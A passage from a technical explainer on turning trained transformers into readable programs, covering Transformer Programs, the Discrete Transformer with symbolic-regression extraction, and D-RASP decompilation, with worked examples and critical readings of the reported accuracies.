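weight of option i = exp((z_i + g_i)/τ) / sum over j of exp((z_j + g_j)/τ)
```

If three options have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 after the noise, their weights are:

| Temperature | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The noise makes the model try different options, and the temperature falls from 3 to 0.01 during training. At the end, Friedman and colleagues keep the option with the highest learned score for each choice.

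They also include counting heads, which add up the values at all matching positions. The first counting heads read a variable that is always 1, so the sum is a count. Each MLP reads two variables and returns a category. Whatever its weights, it is equivalent to a lookup table. For two categorical variables with eight values each, the table has 64 rows. A table can also list counts, because they are whole numbers with a known limit, but it cannot list continuous values. Finally, a linear classifier with ordinary real-valued weights reads the variables and picks the output.

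The conversion to Python is mechanical. Each predicate matrix becomes a function made of `if` statements, and each MLP becomes a table. The program gives the same answers as the discrete model, but its answers may differ from those of the mixture it came from. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained one such model to add numbers. Partway through training, the mixture got 90.50% of the sums right, while the program extracted from it at that point got 14.16% right. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen to 56.12%.

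### Accuracy and the difficulty of training

Friedman and colleagues tested seven tasks from the original RASP work, with inputs of up to 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and 8 for the others. The table gives the share of output tokens that the best program got right.

| Task | With counting heads | Categorical variables only |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.79% | 99.75% |
| Count each token's occurrences (Histogram) | 100% | 83.20% |
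| Count the distinct tokens that occur equally often (Double histogram) | 98.40% | 55.89% |
| Sort | 99.83% | 99.99% |
| List distinct tokens by frequency (Most-Freq) | 75.69% | 64.13% |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.30% | 99.43% |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09% | 99.17% |

With counting heads, accuracy was above 99% on five of the seven tasks. Without them, it fell sharply on the three tasks that are mainly about counting but not on the bracket tasks, even though counting unmatched brackets is the natural way to solve those.

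Token accuracy can make a program look better than it is. When Lee and colleagues repeated the Most-Freq experiment, their best program got 82.89% of the tokens right but only 16.45% of the complete answers.

The programs also scaled badly. With 16 possible tokens and inputs up to 16 tokens long, they fell more than 50 percentage points behind standard transformers in the worst case. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training method, because they could write perfect programs by hand for many of the tasks. Their program for reversing a string, for example, uses one head to find the string's length, an MLP to subtract the current position, and a second head to copy the token from the resulting position.

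They set parts of this solution by hand and left training to find the rest:

| Part left to training | Accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23% to 24% |
| Variables the first head reads | 36% to 44% |
| First head's predicate | 78% to 99% |
| Variables the MLP reads | 94% to 95% |
| Variables the second head reads | 14% to 20% |
| Second head's predicate | 19% to 40% |

In every row, training also had to find the MLP's internal weights and the classifier. It usually found these, but it did badly at choosing which variables the heads should read. With this design, the researcher does not have to search for the operands, but training still does. The training data may also not be enough to determine the program. *ALTA* (2025) proves that if a compiled program is more complex than its training set requires, some of the model's parameters can change freely without affecting any prediction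 on that set.

### Readable steps, unreadable programs

Friedman and colleagues examined a two-layer sorting program of about 300 lines, not counting the classifier's weights. It was more than 99% accurate. This is the main part of one of its heads, condensed:

```
def predicate(position, token):
    if position in {1, 2}:
        return token == "1"
    if position in {3, 4, 5, 6}:
        return token == "4"
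```

If the input contains a 1, this head makes the program more likely to output 1 in the first two places. If it contains a 4, the head makes 4 more likely in the next four places. This helps because small numbers come early in a sorted list, but it is not a step in any standard sorting method. The rest of the program combines many other rules, some more sophisticated.

Lindner and colleagues' four-line RASP program sorts distinct numbers. For each number, it counts how many numbers are no larger and moves the number to that position. This would be hard to express as a Transformer Program, because each row of a predicate matrix matches only one key value, while "no larger than 4" matches several. When Friedman and colleagues allowed more than one match per row, accuracy was similar but the programs were harder to understand.

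Labelled variables don't guarantee an understandable algorithm. A reader can follow every value in the sorting program and still find no overall method shorter than the code. Friedman and colleagues accept that programs for complex tasks are better seen as collections of readable functions than as single readable algorithms.

Lee and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about Most-Freq. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, their program should have returned 4, 3, 1 but returned 4, 4, 1. They traced how the classifier scored the second answer:

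| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Count of the 4s in the input | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Everything else | 15.9 | 15.8 |
| Total | 7.3 | 14.4 |

The program counts the four 4s correctly, but the classifier's weights on this count penalise the right answer more than the wrong one. The trace explains this mistake but not how the program ranks tokens in general, which Lee and colleagues could not recover from its 96 heads and MLPs and 2,145 lines of code.

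The labelled variables were more useful in a smaller program for the Histogram task. Given seven 4s, it answered 6 at every position. The code showed that it had counted to seven correctly, but that the classifier had no label for 7 because the training data contained no example with a count of seven. Lee and colleagues added examples with counts of six and seven and retrained the model from five random seeds. All five versions were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs.

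### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, made three changes to the design:

- As the temperature falls, training moves from softmax to sparsemax, which can give an option a weight of exactly zero. For scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 at a temperature of 1, sparsemax gives weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.
- A learned gate mixes the predicate's attention pattern with one based on continuous scores, depending on how uncertain the predicate's pattern is.
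- The counting heads also receive information about position, so their values no longer have to be whole numbers.

Accuracy rose on six of eight tasks, and the programs became shorter on all eight. On Most-Freq, accuracy rose from 76.44% to 80.80%, and the number of active rules fell from 1,334 to 894. The largest gain was on Double histogram, from 66.78% to 91.81%. However, much of this gain may come from a weak baseline, because Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.40% on that task with the original design.

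The second and third changes also make the programs harder to extract exactly. The example code that Lai-Dang and colleagues print contains predicates but not the gate or the continuous scores, so it is unclear whether the code always gives the same answers as the model.

Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the improvement on Most-Freq. Their implementation of the three changes averaged 64.98% token accuracy over five seeds, compared with 81.78% for the original design. Differences between the two implementations could explain part of the gap.

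## Extracting Python code from the Discrete Transformer

In a Transformer Program, every variable is a category or a count, and every MLP becomes a lookup table. The program therefore can't represent continuous quantities, and a lookup table doesn't show the rule that produced its rows. In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the Discrete Transformer, a design that keeps the variables separate but makes each one a number. They presented it at ICML later that year. "Discrete" refers to the wiring, meaning which step reads which variable. The values can be any real numbers.

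### One number per slot

At each position, the residual stream is a list of numbers. It starts with the input, and each attention head and small MLP appends its output as a new entry, as in a Transformer Program, except that here each entry is a single number. A model with one input, one layer, two heads and two small MLPs ends with five numbers at each position.

Each step chooses its operands with a read matrix, which has one row per operand and one column per number in the stream. After training, each row contains a single 1. If the stream holds 2, 7 and 4, a step with two operands might read:

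```
| 0  1  0 |   | 2 |     | 7 |
| 1  0  0 | · | 7 |  =  | 2 |
              | 4 |
```

The operands are the second number and the first. Each row starts as a weighted mixture, as with the gates of a Transformer Program. A row of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would return 3.9, which is not one of the stored numbers. To turn mixtures into choices, Zhang and colleagues gradually move from softmax to sparsemax, as in Adaptive Transformer Programs. The temperature falls from 10 to 0.1 during training, which takes 50 epochs (passes through the data) for most tasks.

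They tracked how the choices settle by comparing the model's error with the error it would have if every row used only its largest entry. The model's error fell first. The gap between the two errors closed somewhat later, around when nearly all rows had reached their final choice. A program extracted between those two points would therefore do worse than the model, much as Lee and colleagues found when they did this with a Transformer Program partway through training.

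### Heads that copy and MLPs that calculate

A head in this design reads one number as its query and one as its key. It expands each number into a longer vector using learned piecewise linear functions, then takes the dot product of the vectors. Multiplying the two numbers directly would match them poorly, because a positive query would always give the highest score to the largest key. The head then adds a learned bias that depends only on the distance between the two positions. A large bias at distance one is enough for a head to copy the previous number.

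The head has no value or output matrix, and its attention is hard by the end of training, so it copies a number exactly from one position in the sequence.

Small MLPs, which Zhang and colleagues call sub-MLPs, do the arithmetic. Each one usually reads two numbers, passes them through a narrow hidden layer and returns one number. The researchers made this layer narrow to force the model to split a complicated function into steps simple enough for a formula search. A final linear layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream.

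This division of labour is not completely strict. A head can learn to copy the larger of the last two numbers. The value it writes is an exact copy, but choosing it requires a comparison, so the head in effect computes a maximum.

### From the trained model to code

Extraction treats heads and sub-MLPs differently. A formula for a head would have to cover the expanded vectors, the dot products and the final selection. Zhang and colleagues instead record where each head looks on validation data and test two hypotheses about the pattern:

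- **Fixed offset:** the head looks the same number of positions back almost every time.
- **Windowed extremum:** the head looks at the largest or smallest of the last few values.

Consider a head that copies the largest of the last three numbers. On the input 4, 7, 2, 5 it behaves as follows:

| Position | Value at that position | Value copied | Distance back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
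| 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The distance varies, so the fixed-offset test fails, while the test for a maximum over three positions succeeds every time. On an input that only rises, the same head would always copy the current number, and both tests would succeed. The validation data must therefore be varied enough to distinguish the two patterns. Both tests also describe only where a head attends, not how its query and key produce that attention. The attention programs of Hayes and colleagues have the same limit.

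The read matrix identifies each sub-MLP's two operands. PySR receives the values of these operands and the sub-MLP's output at many positions, and searches for a short formula that fits them.

The last stage builds the program backward from the output. It sets very small weights in the final layer to zero, lists the numbers that still contribute, and replaces each with its formula or copying rule. It then does the same for the operands of those formulas until only the original inputs remain. Anything this substitution never reaches is left out of the program. In the model for the AND of two bits, for example, one head had a disordered pattern that fitted neither hypothesis, but the program did not need it because no later step used its output.

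### The parity of two neighbouring bits

The task parity_last2 asks for the XOR of the current bit c and the previous bit p. This is the extracted code in condensed form, where V0 is the input:

```
V1 = V0 from one position back
V2 = V0 from one position back
V3 = 3.57·(V1 − 0.41)·(V0 − 0.41) − 0.61
output = −0.56·V3 + 0.17·V0 + 0.10·V2 + 0.07·V1
```

V0 is c, and both V1 and V2 are p. Their weights in the last line add up to 0.17, so substituting backwards gives:

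```
output = −0.56·(3.57·(p − 0.41)·(c − 0.41) − 0.61) + 0.17c + 0.17p
```

The product expands to:

```
3.57·(p − 0.41)·(c − 0.41) − 0.61 = 3.57cp − 1.464c − 1.464p − 0.010
```

Multiplying by −0.56 and adding the last two terms leaves:

```
output = 0.006 + 0.990c + 0.990p − 1.999cp
```

This is very close to c + p − 2cp, the simplified formula that Zhang and colleagues obtained with the SymPy algebra library.

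| p | c | Printed code | Rounded | c + p − 2cp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.995 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.014 | 0 | 0 |

The remaining errors probably come from the printed coefficients, which have only two decimal places. The trained model's own error on this task was about a millionth.

The program that finds the larger of two numbers simplifies in the same way. Its printed code expands to about 0.99p + 0.99·ReLU(c − p), where p and c now stand for whole numbers. So training arrived at p + ReLU(c − p), the same rule as in the hand-designed model.

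### Formulas that fit only a few points

A sub-MLP that reads two bits has only four possible inputs, and many formulas pass through four points. The AND of two bits is simply their product, but the extracted code contains a division:

```
V5 = 0.19·(3.28·(V0 − 0.49) / (V1 − 0.52) − 3.06)
output = 0.49·V1 + 0.48·V0 + 0.40·V5
```

It gives the right answer for all four pairs. When V1 is a bit, V1 − ½ is either ½ or −½, so dividing by it gives the same result as multiplying by 4(V1 − ½). PySR could have returned either version, so the division in the formula is not evidence that the network divides.

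The program for a running sum modulo 3 has the same weakness on a larger scale. Let s be the previous total plus the new number, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. After substitution, the code computes roughly:

```
output = 0.90 − 0.66/(s + 0.59) − 0.56/(s − 2.53) + 0.155·s
```

| s | Output | s mod 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 2 |

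The output drops from 2 to 0 because s − 2.53 changes sign between s = 2 and s = 3. The formula scores 1.00 on the benchmark because it is right for the five sums that can occur, but it is wrong for the next one. For the same task, Michaud and colleagues used MIPS to extract the program `(b+a)%3` from a recurrent network. This program also scores 1.00, and it works for every sum. MIPS includes the remainder among its operations, but PySR does not by default.

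### Results on the benchmark

Zhang and colleagues compared the extracted programs with MIPS on 24 tasks with whole-number answers, rounding each output to the nearest integer. Their programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 tasks, against 21 for MIPS. On the other four, they scored as follows:

| Task | Discrete Transformer | MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Add two binary numbers (bit_addition) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
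| Check whether brackets balance (balanced_parenthesis) | 0.98 | Below 1.00 |
| Divide a binary number by 3 (div_3) | 0.67 | Below 1.00 |
| Simulate motion in a magnetic field (magnetic) | 0.02 | Below 1.00 |

The two worst results come from failures in training, not extraction. The models' mean squared error in training was 0.22 on div_3 and 112 on the magnetic task, so there was no correct algorithm to extract.

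Even the 0.67 overstates how well the division program divides. In long division by 3, the next digit of the answer is 0 if the remainder so far is 0, the current input bit if it is 1, and 1 if it is 2. If the three remainders are equally common, a program that always repeats the current bit is right about two-thirds of the time without dividing.

Zhang and colleagues also report a root-mean-square error for each task as a measure of how faithful the extraction is. These errors seem to be those of the trained models, not the extracted programs. An earlier version of the paper lists the models' test losses for 17 tasks, and for 15 of them the reported error is the square root of that loss. The errors are therefore good evidence that training succeeded, but evidence for the programs has to come from their accuracy and from the printed code, which anyone can run.

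Five other tasks have continuous values: an exponential moving average, the height of a falling object, a linear drop, a quadratic drop and a damped oscillator. MIPS cannot handle these because it needs discrete hidden states. The Discrete Transformer learned all five with a mean squared error below 0.0001. This is its clearest advantage, since PySR was built to find formulas with real coefficients.

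Zhang and colleagues included only integer tasks whose solutions PySR can write with its default operations, such as addition and division, so the 24 tasks are not a random sample of what transformers can learn. Twenty-two of them are also among Michaud and colleagues' 62 tasks. MIPS solved 19 of those 22 but only 13 of the other 40. The Discrete Transformer's score of 20 out of 24 is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on the 40 omitted tasks.

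### How many operands a step needs

The limit on operands makes the formula search manageable, but it can also make a task impossible to learn. The parity of three bits needs a formula with a term that contains all three:

```
x + y + z − 2(xy + xz + yz) + 4xyz
```

If a one-layer model's heads copy from fixed offsets and each sub-MLP reads two bits, the final layer can only add up functions of pairs of bits, and no such sum contains the term 4xyz. A sub-MLP with three operands can compute that term directly. This probably explains why the models Zhang and colleagues trained on this task (parity_last3) failed with two operands and succeeded with three.

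Another solution would be to add a layer, so that the first layer could compute the XOR of two bits and the second could combine the result with the third bit. In principle, a deep enough model can compute the parity of any number of bits with two operands per step. A few wide steps are harder for PySR, while many narrow steps mean more choices to get right in training.

Since a fourth operand made the error larger again, someone who doesn't know the algorithm in advance would have to try several limits.

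### Redundant heads and program length

Both heads in the parity program copy the previous bit. The program for the sum of two neighbouring numbers has the same redundancy:

```
output = 1.00·V0 + 1.00·V1 + 0.01·V2
```

V1 and V2 are again two copies of the previous number. The squared error is the same however the final layer splits a given total weight between them, so using only one wouldn't lower it. The duplicates make the code longer but don't make the algorithm ambiguous, since both heads carry the same operand.

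Larger models have more room for duplicates. Zhang and colleagues varied model size on three tasks whose printed programs have about 20 lines each. Models with four layers, each with eight heads and eight sub-MLPs, still learned the tasks, but their programs had 102 to 123 lines. The extra modules also made training less stable. Lowering the temperature more slowly helped by giving the competing copies time to settle.

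Regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights, can shorten a program by pushing useless weights below the threshold for removal. A penalty on absolute size discourages only some kinds of duplicate. The final layer of another extracted program gives two identical copies the weights 1.07 and −0.07, whose sizes add up to 1.14, so the penalty would favour a single weight of 1.00. But the penalty is the same for two copies with weights 0.10 and 0.07 as for one copy with weight 0.17. Michaud and colleagues occasionally found a small penalty of this kind useful in MIPS, where it aligned the lattice of hidden states with the axes.

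Some steps in the code do no work at all. The program for a simulated spring contains this line:

```
V4 = (V2 + ((V1 − ((V1 + 2.26) + (V2 − 1.54)))·2.00)) + (V2 + 1.43)
```

V1 and V2 cancel, which leaves V4 = −0.01. The read matrix shows that this sub-MLP reads two variables, but its output depends on neither, so neither is effectively an operand. This is easy to spot in this design because the formula is explicit.

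### Two programs for one spring

The spring task gives the model a force at each time step and asks for the position of an object on a spring. In the simulation, the velocity changes by the force minus the current position, and the position then changes by the velocity. Writing y for position and x for force, we can eliminate the velocity:

```
y(t) = y(t−1) − y(t−2) + x(t)
```

This is the rule in the extracted program. It needs no sub-MLP, only copies of earlier values and the final layer. When Zhang and colleagues hid the two most recent positions from the model, it learned another rule:

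```
y(t) = −y(t−3) + x(t) + x(t−1)
```

The two rules are equivalent. Applying the first rule one step earlier gives y(t−1) = y(t−2) − y(t−3) + x(t−1), and substituting this into the first rule cancels y(t−2). With forces of 3, 1, 4, 1 and 5, starting from rest, both rules give positions of 3, 4, 5, 2 and 2.

The programs respond differently to a changed input. If we replace the fourth position, 2, with 9 before computing the fifth, the first program gives 9 − 5 + 5 = 9, while the second still gives 2. Ordinary test data never contains such an inconsistent history, so no amount of it could distinguish the two programs.

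Training can also choose the less obvious rule without any hiding. For an object that moves freely, without a spring, the direct rule is y(t) = 2y(t−1) − y(t−2) + x(t). The printed program instead simplifies to about:

```
y(t) = 1.5·y(t−1) − 0.5·y(t−3) + x(t) + 0.5·x(t−1)
```

This is also exact when the coefficients are exact. Zhang and colleagues present these results as the discovery of physical laws, which somewhat overstates them. The program predicts the motion correctly, but it has no variable for velocity, and a physicist would have to do some algebra to recognise the law in it.

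Zhang and colleagues value this sort of control because a scientist may want an algorithm of a particular form. When they also removed all the sub-MLPs from a model that had to find the larger of two numbers, the model switched from the ReLU rule to a head that copies the larger number. The extracted algorithm therefore depends on the architecture as well as the task, so the program from a Discrete Transformer is poor evidence about how an ordinary transformer does the same task.

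### Earlier answers as inputs

The spring program reads earlier positions, which are the model's previous outputs. For every task that requires a running state, Zhang and colleagues have the model predict each output from the inputs and the outputs so far. For tasks such as the parity of two neighbouring bits, the model receives only the inputs.

Having the earlier outputs in the input makes tasks with a running state much easier. For example, the model can compute the running parity of ten bits as the XOR of the previous answer and one new bit, without using the other nine. The recurrent networks in MIPS have to learn what to store in the hidden state, while the Discrete Transformer receives the most useful part of that state in its input, so equal scores on these tasks do not mean that the two methods solved equally hard problems. The Discrete Transformer may have failed at division by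 3 partly because the remainder it needs is not one of the earlier outputs.

The setup leaves a trace in the code. The models trained on sequences of ten inputs and ten outputs, and the program for the running sum is:

```
V1 = V0 from nine positions back
output = 1.00·V0 + 1.00·V1
```

If the outputs directly follow the ten inputs, the current entry is the previous total, and the entry nine positions back is the next number to add. The function doesn't build up the totals itself, and it has no rule for the first total, when no earlier total exists.

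The 9 is also correct only for sequences of ten inputs. With twelve, the same line would add a number from two places too far along the list. The program for neighbouring sums looks back one position and works at any length, but the running-sum program does not, even though its rule is just as simple. A person reading the code can work out that 9 should be the length of the input minus one. The extraction method cannot find this because all the sequences used for extraction had the same length.

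## Translating an ordinary trained transformer into a program

Extraction can start from an ordinary transformer rather than a special design like the Discrete Transformer. In February 2026, Huang and colleagues released a method that turns small, conventionally trained GPT-2-style transformers into programs, and presented it at ICML that year. Earlier decompilers, such as the one in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), worked on weights that Tracr had compiled from a program.

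The method translates the whole model exactly and then cuts the translation down. It names each variable by the path that the information took through the model, so it doesn't have to search for the directions in which the model stores its operands.

### Following the paths

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so the residual stream at position t starts as:

```
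x(t) = token(t)·E + pos(t)·P
```

Here token(t) and pos(t) are one-hot vectors that mark the token at position t and the position itself, and the rows of E and P are the learned vectors. The learned vectors may point in any direction, but we know what token(t) and pos(t) contain because they are the input.

An attention head scores pairs of positions. If we leave layer normalisation aside and fold the scaling factor into W_Q, the score multiplies out into four terms:

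```
score(t,s) = x(t)·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·x(s)ᵀ

           = token(t) · [E·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·Eᵀ] · token(s)ᵀ
           + token(t) · [E·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·Pᵀ] · pos(s)ᵀ
           + pos(t)   · [P·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·Eᵀ] · token(s)ᵀ
           + pos(t)   · [P·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·Pᵀ] · pos(s)ᵀ
```

Each bracket is a table that a person can read. In the top one, the entry in row 4 and column 9 shows how strongly a token 4 tends to attend to a token 9. In the bottom one, which does the same for positions, a head that copies the previous token has its largest entries just off the diagonal. A change of basis in the residual stream cancels out, so it does not change any of the four tables.

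The head's output splits in the same way. With a(t,s) for the attention weights:

```
a1(t) = sum over s of a(t,s)·token(s)
a2(t) = sum over s of a(t,s)·pos(s)

head output = a1(t)·E·W_V·W_O + a2(t)·P·W_V·W_O
```

The variable a1 is a weighted tally of tokens. If the head attends equally to a start marker, a, b, a and a separator, a1 holds 2/5 for a and 1/5 for each of the others. The MLP takes token, pos, a1 and a2 together as input and returns a vector m. The output scores are the sum of contributions from all five variables.

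Huang and colleagues write the resulting program in D-RASP, short for Decompiled RASP. Its `select` returns graded scores instead of a yes or no, and a softmax turns a head's summed scores into weights for `aggregate`. `project` converts a variable into scores for the output tokens. A one-layer, one-head model becomes a 13-line program with four selects, two aggregates, one MLP, five projections and the final prediction.

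A second layer repeats the procedure with more variables. One of its heads might read a1, the tokens gathered by the head in layer 1, and gather them again.

### The condition on layer normalisation

Because layer normalisation divides the vector by its standard deviation, each variable's contribution depends on all the others, and the sum doesn't split into separate paths. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the division:

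```
(x − mean) / (standard deviation) · gain + offset   →   (x − mean) · constant + offset
```

If the replacement is exact, one can construct a D-RASP program directly from the weights that provably gives the same output as the transformer on every input. The program's variables also determine the residual stream at every layer through a linear map, so the translation preserves the transformer's internal steps as well as its outputs.

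The main outside support for the assumption is *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), which removed layer normalisation from every GPT-2 model and raised the loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, by only 0.03. But the paper fine-tuned the models to adapt to the change, whereas Huang and colleagues fit constants to a model that has already finished training. The paper shows that a transformer can learn to do without the division, but a model that hasn't been fine-tuned this way may still use it.

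### Why the exact program is so long

Every head makes a new copy of every variable it can read, and its scores need a separate table for every pair of variables. With v variables, that means v² selects and v aggregates per head. Huang and colleagues also try to split each MLP into one function per input, which doubles the number of variables again. For their model with four layers of four heads, the count goes as follows:

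| Layer | Variables before | Selects and aggregates | MLP lines | Variables after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,680 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,800 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,008,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Another 20,000 projections, a bias and the prediction bring the total to 16,201,616 lines. Here the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, and the number of selects grows a hundredfold. The width of the residual stream doesn't change these counts, because its effect is contained in the tables. This is an advantage over earlier translations of transformers into logic, which usually need a formula for every dimension of the stream.

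### Pruning the program

Pruning looks for a small part of the program that is enough to reproduce the model's predictions. Huang and colleagues give each connection a learned probability of staying. A connection that they cut delivers a constant vector instead of the real activation, and training chooses the constant that does the least damage. (Zero and mean ablation fix that constant in advance.) The training objective is:

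```
difference between the program's and the model's predictions
  + λ · (number of connections kept)
```

A larger λ gives a shorter program that matches the model less well. Huang and colleagues try many values and keep the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 0.9. They never write out all 16 million lines, because they prune from coarse to fine:

1. Cut connections between whole heads and MLPs, which removes every path through each connection at once, and fit the constants for layer normalisation.
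2. Expand what remains into separate paths and prune those.
3. Expand the scores of the remaining heads into tables for pairs of variables and prune the tables.

The program for finding the most frequent character has three lines left. It tallies all the tokens with equal weight, uses the tally directly as the output scores, and predicts the token with the highest score. On the input a, b, a, it predicts a, which has a score of 2/5. The program for a one-layer model trained on the same task started at 56 lines and shrank to the same three.

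The three lines are sufficient for the predictions, but the model may also use components that pruning removed from the program, such as a duplicate head.

### Simplifying what remains

An MLP with several inputs is hard to read, so Huang and colleagues replace it with a sum of newly fitted MLPs that read one variable each:

```
MLP(token, pos, a1, a2)  ≈  f₁(token) + f₂(pos) + f₃(a1) + f₄(a2)
```

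In the final programs, 88% of MLP operations have a single input. An MLP cannot be split into single-input operations when its inputs interact. For example, one model has to accept strings with an even number of a's. It finds the position of the start marker, which varies because training shifts each input by a random offset, and allows the string to end only if the current position is an even distance from the marker. Like XOR, this check depends on its two inputs jointly, so Huang and colleagues kept that MLP whole.

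Finally, they try to replace tables and MLPs with simple operations from a library, such as "attend to the same token", "attend to the previous position" or "keep only the largest entry". If no operation preserves enough match accuracy, they push a table's entries towards zero and whole numbers. For an MLP, they list sample inputs beside the output tokens each input promotes.

The library covers 34% of selects, 30% of projections and 19% of MLP operations. The rest are still learned tables or small networks that a person has to interpret, so the number of lines understates the length of many programs.

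### Sorting 10, 15, 4, 9

The sorting program has five lines. This version uses different variable names:

```
scores  = select(query=token, key=token, table=A)
tally   = aggregate(scores, token)
choice  = MLP(tally)
output  = softmax(project(choice))
```

(The original puts the projection and the softmax on separate lines.) The model reads the list and a separator, then writes the sorted list one number at a time. Each number it writes becomes the next query. Table A gives the highest scores to keys slightly larger than the query, and the scores fall as the keys get larger. When the query is the separator, the smallest number scores highest. The MLP then selects a number by keeping the largest entry in the tally.

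| Current token | Larger numbers in the list | Most weight on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 4, 9, 10, 15 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 9, 10, 15 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 10, 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | none | no single number | end |

When no number is larger than the current one, attention spreads out and the MLP responds to the spread-out tally by ending the list. The head can also see the numbers already written, but none of them is larger. The rule relies on the task's guarantee that no number repeats, because given two 10s, it would write only one.

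A person could restate the program as "write the smallest number greater than the last one", and this restatement would match the model better than the extracted program does. The model sorts at least 97.8% of lists correctly in every range of lengths tested, and any correct sorter agrees with it on those lists. The extracted program's match accuracy, which counts an input as a match only if every output token agrees, was 0.95 after pruning and 0.90 after the simplifications. Mergesort would also match the model on at least 97.8% of lists, so the evidence that the model works by finding the next larger number comes from table A rather than from match accuracy.

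### Counting from 12 to 16

In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 12 and 16, and has to write 12, 13, 14, 15, 16. Most of the work is a single projection from the current token to the next one. Its table has large entries one place to the right of the diagonal:

| Current token | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
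| 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ones stand for large scores. Two attention heads start and stop the count, which this table can't do. They favour the smaller of the two numbers at the separator and larger numbers after that. At 16 there is no larger number, and the resulting signal to stop outweighs the table's score for 17. The program's match accuracy is 0.92.

The program for repeatedly adding one looks up each number's successor instead of doing addition, and would work equally well on the alphabet. The sorting program also treats numbers as symbols, and only table A encodes their order. Both programs can handle sequences longer than those in training, but neither has a table row for numbers outside the vocabulary.

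### Which models have short programs

Huang and colleagues had a theoretical reason to test models on longer inputs. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) had proved that transformers trained with an idealised procedure generalise to longer inputs if the task has a program in C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting, and the training inputs are long enough. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that C-RASP assumes a fixed, finite set of tokens. A restricted form of D-RASP, with rounded values and no position variable, computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP.

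That theory links the existence of a program to generalisation but doesn't show that a trained model uses the program. To test whether it does, Huang and colleagues trained models with up to four layers on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them at lengths up to 150. They counted a model as generalising if it got at least 90% of inputs right at lengths from 101 to 150. The table includes only the model that generalised best on each task.

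| Tasks | Number of tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, model generalises | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic, model does not | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, model generalises | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, model does not | 3 | 0 |

The algorithmic tasks include copying, sorting and finding the most frequent character. In the formal-language tasks, the model reads a string and must predict which symbols may come next under a rule such as "brackets must balance".

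Whether a transformer can be decompiled depends on the model as well as the task. Two models learned to copy strings without repeated tokens, and both were perfectly accurate at training lengths. The model with two layers and one head per layer was 99% accurate on the longest strings and could be decompiled into a short program. The model with four layers and four heads per layer scored 0% on those strings and could not be decompiled.

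The link between generalising and decompiling is weaker across models trained with different random seeds. Huang and colleagues trained ten models on each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, all ten generalised but only seven decompiled. For a task that interleaves three majority votes, none of the ten generalised but two decompiled. The programs often stayed the same across seeds. Ten models that find the most frequent character had seven different circuits after pruning, but all reduced to the same program.

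One training run shows that a model can also change its algorithm with almost no change in accuracy. Partway through learning to copy strings with no repeated pairs, the model was 99.8% accurate on the longest strings. Its program at that point compared the last two tokens in separate steps and added the scores. The final model was 99.7% accurate, but it used an MLP to combine three tokens into a single variable before comparing.

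### What a failure means

Huang and colleagues expect models that fail on longer inputs to rely on heuristics, so they regard the failure to decompile these models as a finding about transformers rather than a fault in the method.

Some further tests by Huang and colleagues support this. A program has to match the model at every length up to 150, including lengths where a failing model's answers may be erratic. To avoid this difficulty, they took six models that were at least 99.4% accurate at training lengths but poor on longer inputs, and required a match only at training lengths. They could then decompile three of them. For the other three, making layer normalisation linear still reduced match accuracy to nearly zero. They also pruned the models that had failed, this time keeping the original layer normalisation, and most still needed a large share of their connections.

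The five generalising models that the method failed to decompile are harder to explain in this way. All five were perfectly accurate at every length, and the method failed because it could not make their layer normalisation linear. Huang, Yang and colleagues had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the same 17 languages. Since only nine were decompiled, at least four languages with a known program were not. One involves brackets nested at most three deep, although the method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. A program for depth three would need only a different limit, so the failure probably has more to do with that particular model, or with the method, than with the task.

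A model could also use the division in layer normalisation as a step in its algorithm, and D-RASP cannot express that step. The paper's interpretation is therefore more plausible for the models that fail on longer inputs, where several tests give consistent results, than for these five.

### How little of this is arithmetic

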